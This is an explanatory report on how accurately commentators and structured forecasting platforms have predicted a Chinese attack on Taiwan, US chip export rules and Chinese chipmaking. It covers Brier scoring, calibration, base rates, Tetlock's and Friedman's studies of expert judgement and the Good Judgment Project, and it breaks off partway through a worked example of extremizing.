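# Pundit predictions and structured forecasts on Taiwan, export controls and chip supply: the track record

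## Commentary, forecasts and how accuracy is scored

People who make plans about artificial intelligence have to judge whether China will attack Taiwan, how the United States will change its rules on selling chips abroad, and how fast Chinese firms will learn to make advanced chips. They can draw on pundit-style predictions or structured forecasts. A pundit-style prediction is a public statement about the future by a commentator or an official, usually without a probability, a deadline or a test of whether it came true. A structured forecast is a probability, recorded in advance and scored afterwards, that a defined event will happen by a stated date.

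Commentary and forecasts can seem to conflict, leaving a planner unsure which to believe. Suppose a commentator said in December 2025 that war over Taiwan was coming. RAND's *Forecasted Questions* records that in the same month the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site run by the American research institute RAND, put the chance at 1%.

The 1% for RAND's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* covers an attack by China's armed forces within the next six months, while the commentator named no period. If the chance stayed at 1% in every half-year, it would add up to about 18% over ten years (1 − 0.99²⁰), and someone who believed that could fairly call war a serious prospect, so the two statements might both be right. A company placing next quarter's chip order and a government deciding where to subsidise a factory would also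 want forecasts for different periods. The credibility of either source depends on its track record, which can include only statements that someone can score.

### Why these events matter to AI

Training and running large AI models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the advanced logic chips that AI needs (chips that calculate rather than store data) at about 90%. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, attributes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips to a single company, TSMC.

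The figure depends a lot on which chips count as advanced. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* used older data from the research firm TrendForce and reported that Taiwan had 68% of world capacity for a broad class of modern chips (the 16/14-nanometre generation and finer) and 80% for chips that need extreme ultraviolet light, the finest printing method. The narrow definition is the relevant one for AI because the best AI chips are at the leading edge. According to the Stimson Center, the US government wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term. Even if it meets that target, a war over Taiwan would still cut off most of the supply.

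Export controls are government rules that forbid or require a licence for the sale of goods abroad, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. The background to RAND's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) explains that the machines matter as much as the chips because China imported most of the chips it used, and its own factories depended on equipment from five companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. As long as China cannot buy or copy that equipment, it needs foreign chips, and a ban on selling them hurts. If Chinese firms build good substitutes, the ban loses most of its effect. A forecast about export rules is therefore of little use without a forecast about Chinese chipmaking.

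### From a sentence to a question

A prediction such as "War over Taiwan is coming" can never be proved wrong, because its author can always say that the war is still on its way. Von Sydow (2024), in a review of Taiwan forecasts titled *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, writes that a formally complete forecast includes an outcome, a likelihood and a timeframe. This prediction has at most an outcome, and a vague one, since "war" could mean a landing, a blockade or an exchange of fire between two ships.

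US officials think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). This forecast specifies an event and a date but no probability, and "unlikely" could mean 3% or 30%.

Here is the commentator's sentence again, as a structured forecast (the 6% is only for illustration):

> Will Chinese military forces control any part of the main island of Taiwan for 24 consecutive hours before 1 January 2028? The forecast probability is 6%. The answer is yes if at least two of Reuters, AP, the BBC and the New York Times report such control. Blockades, missile strikes, cyberattacks and landings on outlying islands do not count.

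Everything after the probability is part of the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer to a question is yes or no. The 24-hour rule and the reliance on major news media come from a RAND (2022) question on whether China would take possession of an island that Taiwan controls.

Good criteria are hard to write. RAND's *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army invade Taiwan by May 31, 2021?* (2020) defined "invade" as starting hostilities for the purpose of annexation. A judge would have had to decide what Beijing's purpose was, and a missile barrage with no landing might have counted. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) is much more precise. It requires at least two deaths across both sides combined and excludes cyberattacks on their own. Fighters whose status is disputed count as government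 forces if a UN member state other than China alleges that they are.

The wording matters because events that a newspaper could run under the same headline, "Taiwan crisis", can have very different odds. In January 2026 the crowd gave that lethal clash a 16% chance of happening by 1 October. In March the crowd on Good Judgment Open's *Will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic of China of flying* gave a chance of about 70% that Taiwan would accuse China of flying military aircraft over the main island or its territorial waters.

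A forecast depends just as much on its deadline. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) is a Metaculus question with several deadlines. In November 2025 the forecasters gave 0.4% for "2026" and 10% for "2028". Each label means *before* that year begins, so Metaculus closed the "2025" row as a no on 1 January 2025. Earlier in 2025 the forecasters had given 25% for "2030" and 35% for "2035".

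Structured forecasts also sometimes disagree with one another. In November 2025 a smaller group of 90 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a full-scale blockade of Taiwan before 2030 at 40%. Spread evenly, that is about 6% in each half-year, compared with 1% on the RAND site for a blockade, an invasion or an attack. Unless the Metaculus forecasters expected nearly all of the danger to come late in the period, the two groups' estimates differed about sixfold.

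### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes/no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is total confidence in the wrong answer every time, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On the question about an invasion by May 2021, the final crowd forecast was 5% and no invasion came, so the crowd scored 0.05² = 0.0025.

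For concreteness, here are two invented forecasters, one cautious and one bold, on five invented questions with a one-year deadline.

| Event | Happened? | Cautious | Score | Bold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China blockades Taiwan | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.6400 |
| The US tightens its chip export rules | Yes | 70% | 0.0900 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| The US lifts a ban on one chipmaking machine | No | 30% | 0.0900 | 10% | 0.0100 |
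| A Chinese firm sells a chip above a set speed | No | 20% | 0.0400 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| TSMC opens another American factory | Yes | 60% | 0.1600 | 90% | 0.0100 |
| **Average** | | | **0.0765** | | **0.1330** |

The bold forecaster came closer on four of the five questions but got the worse overall score. Because the formula squares each error, the 80% forecast of a blockade accounts for 96% of that forecaster's total. Audiences tend to judge commentators by counting correct predictions, and the main practical difference is that under the formula one large error can outweigh better forecasts on several other questions.

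Some researchers use Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors over every possible answer. On a yes/no question, the error on "no" is as large as the error on "yes", so each score doubles and the scale runs from 0 to 2. On this scale, the cautious forecaster gets 0.153, the bold one gets 0.266, and constant 50% answers get 0.5. Anyone comparing scores from two studies has to check which version each used.

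The longer version also works for questions with more than two answers. In 2020 and 2021, forecasters on the RAND site's predecessor estimated what share of those five equipment makers' revenue would come from China in 2021. The final crowd forecast, as RAND records it, put 4%, 14%, 44%, 29% and 8% on five ranges, and the range given 44% was correct. The score is 0.04² + 0.14² + (0.44 − 1)² + 0.29² + 0.08², or about 0.43. Giving each range 20% would have scored 0.8.

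The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q. Neither exaggerating for attention nor hedging to stay safe improves the expected score. (A commentator, whose income may depend on attention, faces rather different incentives.)

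One weakness of the Brier score that matters a lot for Taiwan is that easy questions produce good scores. On Metaculus' *In 2023 will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan?* the crowd gave 0.1%, which earned a score of 0.000001. A few dozen questions like that would make almost anyone look like an excellent forecaster. The RAND site dealt with this by ranking forecasters on a relative Brier score, which compares them with others who answered the same questions.

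The other weakness is that the score differs little between small probabilities. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 5% does worse on average than one who says 1% by only 0.04², or 0.0016 per question, which is tiny compared with the ordinary misses in the table. Yet a 5% chance of a blockade justifies spending five times as much on insurance as a 1% chance. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, where higher is better, and these differ far more between forecasts of 1% and 5% if the event happens.

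### Calibration, base rates and single outcomes

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Lennart Heim, who forecast on the RAND site and its predecessors, describes a workshop where participants practise calibration by answering questions such as how many cows there are on the planet. Hardly anyone knows the answer, so they have to work out how unsure they are.

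Good forecasting takes more than calibration. If 30% of the events in a set happen, a person who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone tell which events to prepare for.

Accuracy is also very hard to check for rare events. A forecaster who rightly gives 1% to each of a hundred separate events has a 37% chance of seeing none of them happen. If the true chance were 3% each, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none happened. It therefore takes on the order of a hundred cases to tell 1% from 3%, and six-month forecasts about Taiwan provide two cases a year.

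For the same reason, one outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A planner might be unsure whether the chance of an attack in any half-year is 1% or 20%. Six months without an attack would be 99% likely on the low estimate and 80% likely on the high one, which favours the low estimate by a factor of only 1.24. It would take about fourteen such half-years, or seven years, to favour it by 20 to 1. A single attack would favour the high estimate by 20 to 1, but even then the forecasters who said 1% might have been right about the odds. Scores on the five invented questions also depend heavily on one outcome. Had the blockade happened, the cautious forecaster would have scored 0.257 and the bold one 0.013.

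A flat 100% is the exception, because one failure refutes it.

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. According to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in a small RAND tournament, uses historical data to set a base rate before building a model.

No one invaded Taiwan's main island in the 76 years from 1950 to 2025. Zero is a poor estimate of the chance of an invasion, so statisticians often use Laplace's rule of succession, which here adds one imaginary year with an invasion and one without. That gives (0 + 1) / (76 + 2), or 1.3% a year and just over 0.6% per half-year. This is not far from the RAND crowd's 1%, which also covered blockades and other attacks.

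The base rate depends heavily on which events are counted, though. Chinese forces captured the Yijiangshan islands in 1955 and shelled Kinmen in 1958, so the base rate for force against *any* territory that Taiwan's government holds is well above zero. And for most of those 76 years China lacked the military means to invade, but von Sydow points out that this is no longer true. Setting a base rate was not an aim of the studies in that review, and von Sydow concedes that the event may be too unprecedented for historical data to help. That concession seems too generous. China's growing strength is a reason to go above 1.3% a year, perhaps well above, but a forecaster who starts there needs to present strong, specific evidence to get anywhere near certainty.

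### Polls and markets

On a prediction poll, people enter probabilities and the site combines them, which is called aggregation. This helps because an average is more reliable than most of the individual forecasts in it. Some projects then push the result towards 0 or 1, which is called extremizing, on the theory that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are prediction polls open to anyone. The RAND site also asked participants to give a reason for each estimate, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

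The RAND Forecasting Initiative appears under three names in the literature. It began as Foretell, a pilot project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, in January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a programme to support US government decisions that the University of Maryland helped to run. RAND (2024) then announced that INFER had been renamed the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The programme has since ended, but it left a fuller record than most commentators do. RAND's read-only archive covers 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions, with the outcome of each question.

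A prediction market is an exchange where contracts pay out if an event happens, so its prices can serve as probabilities. The two relevant here are Polymarket and Kalshi. In November 2026, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* could bet on the value of the AI company Anthropic when it first sells shares to the public. For the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, a Yes share cost 68.3 cents and a No share cost 37.3 cents. The winning share pays a dollar, so buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. The 65.5% probability shown on the page is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3.

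That gap matters little in the middle of the scale but more near the bottom. For a valuation below $1.25 trillion, the same arithmetic gives anything from 0.6% to 2.4%, and the page shows 1.5%. A market price of 1% or 2% for a disaster warrants the same caution.

*Can prediction markets create the future they predict?* (Horvitz, 2026) notes that people bet on war, but not every exchange allows it. Kalshi prohibits contracts on war, missile strikes and assassination, explaining in *Banned markets* that markets should not reward harm and that its US regulator does not allow such contracts. The nearest substitute is a contract on whether the State Department will issue a Level 4 ("do not travel") advisory for Taiwan. In May 2026, Solflare's *Will the US issue a Level 4 travel advisory for Taiwan?* showed prices of 15% for an advisory before 2027 and 36% for one before 2028. Six months earlier,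 Metaculus forecasters had given a full-scale invasion before 2028 a 10% chance. The State Department can also issue a Level 4 advisory over a blockade, a war scare or an epidemic, so 36% is at best a loose upper bound on the probability those traders gave an invasion.

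## Two large studies that scored expert judgement

Commentators rarely give probabilities, so anyone scoring them has to ask for some. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for about twenty years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman put similar questions to military officers and civilian officials, and published his results in 2025. Both found serious overconfidence. Tetlock's book doesn't support the stronger claim people often cite it for, that experts predict no better than chimps throwing darts.

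### Twenty years of three-way questions

Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that Tetlock recruited 284 people whose jobs included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends". They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience in their field. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, dates Tetlock's study to 1987–2003.

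The basic question offered three outcomes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election. Another example divides economic growth into below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so each point stood for a probability of 10%. Every expert answered questions both inside and outside their own field.

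This format probably explains why accounts of the study disagree about its size. Tschoegl and Armstrong count 82,361 forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, say about 29,000, and other accounts say 28,000. Each answered question contains three probabilities, so counting answered questions instead of probabilities reduces 82,361 to about 27,450, which is close to the smaller figures.

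Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the book's results on an accuracy score where higher is better and the average expert gets zero.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
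| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
| Experts who think like "foxes" | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Equal odds on every outcome (the "chimp") | −0.01 |
| Experts who think like "hedgehogs" | −0.025 |
| Recent base rate, narrow set of cases | −0.025 |
| Recent base rate, broad set of cases | −0.045 |

The extrapolation rules use only a country's recent figures and predict that whatever it has been doing lately will continue. They beat the experts. The formal models, which estimate a variable from its own past values and those of other variables, did far better than the rules. They explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%.

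Experts did beat two of the rules, which set the probability of each outcome by how often it had occurred in the recent past. Those two rules did worse than giving every outcome equal odds, so using a base rate from the wrong period or the wrong set of countries can be worse than using no base rate.

A large part of the experts' trouble was that they gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, as LeCompte reports in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists made this mistake more than people forecasting outside their field. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that things they were 90% confident would happen did so about 70% of the time.

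### The chimp

Tetlock has rejected the popular summary that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimps, although the table seems to support it, since the average expert is only 0.01 ahead of the chimp. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the book did not show this, and that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* had earlier said that many experts have trouble beating "the proverbial dart-throwing chimp", and Tetlock was a lead author of that issue.

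The "chimp" gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, which is hard to beat because it never puts a high probability on something that doesn't happen. On the longer version of the Brier score, where lower is better, it always gets (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.67. Suppose an expert puts 80% on one outcome and 10% on each of the others. The expert scores 0.06 if the favoured outcome happens and 1.46 if it doesn't, so has to be right about 57% of the time to match the chimp. An expert who is right half the time clearly knows something, because a guess would be right a third of the time, but averages 0.76, which is worse than the chimp. A chimp that really threw darts, and put 100% on whichever outcome its dart hit, would average 1.33.

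The chimp's equal odds also benefit from the way the questions were written, an objection Collins relays from the economist Bryan Caplan. The questions offered only three sensible ranges, so the experts had no chance to reject silly answers such as growth of a million per cent. By setting those ranges, Tetlock had already done some of the forecasting for the chimp.

Undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts (Collins calls their performance "truly woeful"). But the experts did about as well outside their own field as inside it. General political knowledge evidently helps a lot, but specialising further seems to have added little on these questions. The comparison with extrapolation counts most against relying on an expert, because extrapolation did better and takes almost no effort.

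### Hedgehogs, foxes and fame

Some experts scored much better than others, and Tetlock looked for the reasons. The way they thought mattered, but education, years of experience, access to classified information and political leaning made no significant difference. Tetlock borrowed two terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to describe how the experts thought. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, combine ideas from different traditions and doubt their own predictions. He used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale between the two.

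Foxes were more accurate than random guessing and hedgehogs were less accurate. Hedgehogs did even worse inside their own field than outside it, while foxes did better inside theirs. Tetlock's explanation, in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, is that hedgehogs use their knowledge selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions.

They were also slow to learn. Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for how far new evidence should move a belief. When events went against their predictions, hedgehogs moved their beliefs 19% as far as the theorem required and foxes 59%, according to LeCompte. When events went their way, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes. Both kinds of expert explained away their misses, though hedgehogs did so more often. They said that the event had almost happened, that it was merely late, or that their prediction had been the right mistake to make.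 Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these excuses, but the gap closed only when he gave implausibly generous credit for near misses.

Hedgehogs are more useful as a group because their extreme errors point in different directions. When Tetlock averaged their forecasts, the result was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Tschoegl, who used to forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, noticed that his clients never relied on one source. He and Armstrong say that, in effect, the clients consulted four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one, which gave them an average and an idea of the range. Someone reading about Taiwan could do the same, provided the hedgehogs disagree.

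Foxes err too, by taking too many scenarios seriously. Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then divided into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but with the detailed scenarios they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. A planner who works through a dozen vivid ways a blockade of Taiwan could begin also risks overestimating their combined probability.

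The best-known finding about pundits, that the more famous ones did worse, rests on weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes a "mild negative correlation" between fame and accuracy and lists it among background factors that were not statistically significant. LeCompte reports that experts with more media prominence were more overconfident, but doesn't say by how much.

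Tetlock's wider argument relies on thinking style. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, he writes that the qualities the media prize in pundits are nearly the opposite of those that go with good judgement. He told Knowledge at Wharton that a television producer will prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia to one who thinks little will change. This is plausible, but it describes an incentive and doesn't measure who gets invited. A planner who discounts commentators for being famous is relying on one of the book's weakest results. The evidence for discounting those who explain everything with one idea is much stronger.

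Tetlock said in the same interview that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. She lost, so the cautious experts scored 0.49 on the ordinary Brier scale and the confident ones scored 0.90 or 0.96, though a single election is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

The main study's experts were answering a researcher's questions, which is a different activity from writing a column. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock and colleagues concede that the study was not designed to get the best performance out of anyone. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, so there were no public winners or losers. Anonymity also removes the main reason to exaggerate, and on that account published commentary might be even less accurate. On the other hand, columnists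 choose their subjects, can spend a week on one, and can keep quiet when they have nothing to say. Tetlock's experts probably gave many of their answers off the top of their heads. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. (Collins adds that haste is a poor excuse for the results inside the experts' own fields, where they should have had ideas ready.)

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, makes a different criticism, arguing that Tetlock chose experts for how many facts they knew and gave much less weight to their command of theory and method. On this view, a scholar of negotiation might predict Chinese policy better than a scholar of China, and the study can't rule that out. Bueno de Mesquita builds forecasting models from game theory, so he has an interest in the answer, but the formal models' large lead in Tetlock's own results does suggest that method matters more than facts.

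### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Kokotajlo quotes a later statement by Tetlock that experts' accuracy in the original project fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. A small side study, which Tetlock and his colleagues wrote up only in 2022 and 2023, had more mixed results. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders by secession, force or negotiation. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

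Specialists' forecasts on nuclear weapons were clearly more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the generalists. Three countries on the list went nuclear: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, 74% of the specialists' forecasts for these events were above 50%, compared with 41% of the generalists'. Of all the specialists' forecasts above 50%, 23% were false alarms, compared with 45% for the generalists.

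Specialists scored 0.097 on borders and generalists scored 0.092, which is no real difference. Specialists gave a probability above 50% to 37% of the changes that happened, and generalists did so for 34%. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period got longer.

The samples are very small. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists on nuclear weapons, as were 11 of the 34 in 1997, and only nine people counted as specialists on borders. The specialists' lead depends heavily on how they judged three countries. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had picked easy questions in a calm period of history.

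China and Taiwan were on the list of possible border disputes, but the nine specialists had written about secession, civil wars or border disputes in general, and they had to judge cases ranging from Quebec to Kashmir-style disputes between China and India. The study suggests that general expertise in territorial conflict is not enough to give forecasters an advantage. It does not show that specialists on Taiwan would have no advantage in predicting a war there.

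In the 1997 round, the experts also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The nuclear specialists said 5% and the others said 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse than the others if someone had. Experts who dismiss the risk of a catastrophe will nearly always score well until it happens.

### Friedman's security officials

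Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested people much closer to actual decisions. Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 1,894 national security officials at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and 73% were serving military personnel. In most groups over 90% of the students took part, which limits self-selection.

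The officials each estimated how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, making 63,130 judgements in all. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only about 4% of the judgements concerned the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Friedman presents the results as a calibration curve, which plots the share of statements that were true against the probability people gave them. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. The officials' curve was much too flat. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

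The officials' Brier scores were correspondingly poor, averaging 0.280. Friedman compares them with 0.250, the score for always answering 50%, and 0.335, the expected score for picking whole percentages from 0 to 100 at random. About 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.250, and 16% scored worse than 0.335.

The officials had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, since statements they rated 90% were true far more often than statements they rated 10%. But their overconfidence cancelled the benefit to their scores. Answering 90% when 57% of the statements are true gives a worse average score (0.354) than answering 57% (0.245). Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

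The curve is also lopsided. When officials said 90% they were off by 33 percentage points, but when they said 10% they were off by only 22, which suggests that they believed false statements more readily than they doubted true ones. The wording of the questions could have produced this by accident, so Friedman ran an experiment. Half of a group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Merely asking whether something is true seems to make people think it is more likely. Asking whether China will invade Taiwan may have the same effect. Friedman's remedy is to spread the probability over several possible outcomes at once.

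A small amount of training helped. Friedman had 689 randomly chosen officials spend about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't read it, and greater caution accounts for 91% of the improvement. The trained officials still did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Each person took the survey only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

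Friedman advises people to treat something that seems likely as closer to 60% than to 90%, and something that seems unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. This works for a survey in which about half the statements were true, judging by the curve. It would be bad advice for a rare event, because it could turn a 10% forecast of an invasion in the next six months into 40%. Overconfident forecasts of rare events need to move towards the base rate, which may be close to zero.

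### Quick answers and finished analysis

The survey measured intuition. Officials answered quickly, without looking anything up and with nothing at stake, whereas a real assessment might take weeks and involve several people. Friedman accepts this limit but argues that first impressions influence later analysis and that leaders often decide in a hurry. The emphasis on present facts is less of a problem than it appears, because officials were even more overconfident on the questions about the future, though those questions may have been harder. Using words instead of numbers made little difference. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

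By contrast, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from finished intelligence work by the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat and, according to Friedman, found them systematically underconfident. The analysts' probabilities were too close to 50%, so events they called likely happened more often than they estimated, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Applying Friedman's correction to these forecasts would have made them less accurate.

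Both results can be true. Some scholars think that intelligence agencies discourage analysts from taking risks, and an official who quickly answers 90% in a survey may well write 70% in a report that colleagues will check. The Canadian forecasts may also have been easier, and they came from one office. Friedman also cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates, which found overconfidence at first and improvement over time.

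Newspaper columnists have time to think, as the Canadian analysts did, but they gain readers by sounding sure and seldom face a reviewer who asks for a probability. Overconfidence therefore seems the more likely fault in their commentary, and readers have more reason to tone down a columnist's "almost certain" than an intelligence report's.

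## The claim that forecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent

In November 2013, David Ignatius reported in his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* that top forecasters "drawn from universities and elsewhere" had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Wikipedia and American public radio repeated the figure, and people still use it to argue for trusting forecasters over specialists. Researchers later measured a gap of about 35%, but the two groups' forecasts had also been combined in different ways. When both groups used the same kind of system, the gap shrank to about 10%, which could have been chance.

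### The tournament

Ignatius was writing about the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers some years after his study of experts. It was one of five university-based teams in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid for the tournament under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. The teams competed to produce the most accurate daily probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

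*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They had to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions was paid $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. The volunteers were therefore "amateurs", as the popular story calls them, only in the sense that nobody employed them to analyse politics.

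Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked. According to Kokotajlo, the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. A question about an invasion of Taiwan within six months would not have qualified if the RAND crowd's 1% forecast was reasonable. The tournament is good evidence about forecasts of events like a change to an export rule by the summer, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of rare disasters.

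### Training, teams and selection

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different training and ways of working so it could measure what each one added. In the first year, some got no training, while others got about 45 minutes on either building scenarios or probability. The probability training covered looking for similar past cases, averaging estimates from polls, models and experts, and watching for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, some argued in teams of up to 25 on a website, and the rest traded on a prediction market.

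Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. Teams did better than people who could only see others' forecasts, who in turn did better than people who saw no other forecasts.

After the first year, the project took the five best performers from each of the 12 combinations of training and working method. It called these 60 people, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts while a question was open. It uses the version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly over all the answers would have scored 0.53.

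| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Compared with untrained people working alone, trained people working alone scored 8% better in the middle two weeks, untrained teams 18%, trained teams 28% and superforecasters 51%. Volunteers chose their own questions, so some groups may have picked easier ones, but teams and superforecasters kept their lead when Mellers and colleagues compared people on the same question. The benefit of training was less consistent, and trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week.

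The top 60 didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if they had simply been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years in a row, and Kokotajlo says about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. This is strong evidence of skill, but not a clean measure of it, because the whole group moved into elite teams and no equally good forecasters stayed behind for comparison. Some of the superforecasters' lead must come from arguing with each other.

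*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examines what the better forecasters had in common, using more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 participants. They scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, and were more open-minded. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the behavior that best predicted accuracy was how often they updated their forecasts. Columns usually aren't revised after publication, which puts columnists at a disadvantage against forecasters who can update daily.

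Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that the Good Judgment Project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and rival teams by 30% to 70%. IARPA stopped funding the rival teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. Tetlock and colleagues report that 86.2% of the project's best combined daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

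### How the winning formula worked

The project's formula for those combined forecasts gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with a good record. It then extremized the result, which means it moved the probability closer to 0% or 100%. According to the 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues, the whole procedure beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%.

Extremizing works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of an event. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%.

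1. Convert each probability to log-odds: ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386.
2. Average them: (0.405 + 0.847 + 1.386) / 3 = 0.880.
3. Multiply by the extremizing factor, here 2: 1.759.
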